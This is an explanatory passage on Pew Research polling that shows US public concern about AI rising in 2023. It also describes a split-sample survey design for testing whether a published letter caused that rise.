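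In the longest series of polls, concern about AI rose sharply in 2023, but the cause is hard to identify. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in December 2022 and 52 percent in early August 2023. It has stayed close to half or a little above since. By August 2023, ChatGPT had become widely known, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and the pause letter and the extinction statement had both appeared. Any of these could have caused the rise, and so could the news coverage that connected them.

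A pollster who knew that a letter was coming could test whether it raised concern by interviewing a random half of a sample in the two days before publication and the other half in the two days after. If the second half was more concerned, and there was no other AI news that week, the letter would be the most likely cause. Asking people whether they had heard of the letters wouldn't settle the question, because those who follow AI news closely would also have heard about GPT-4.
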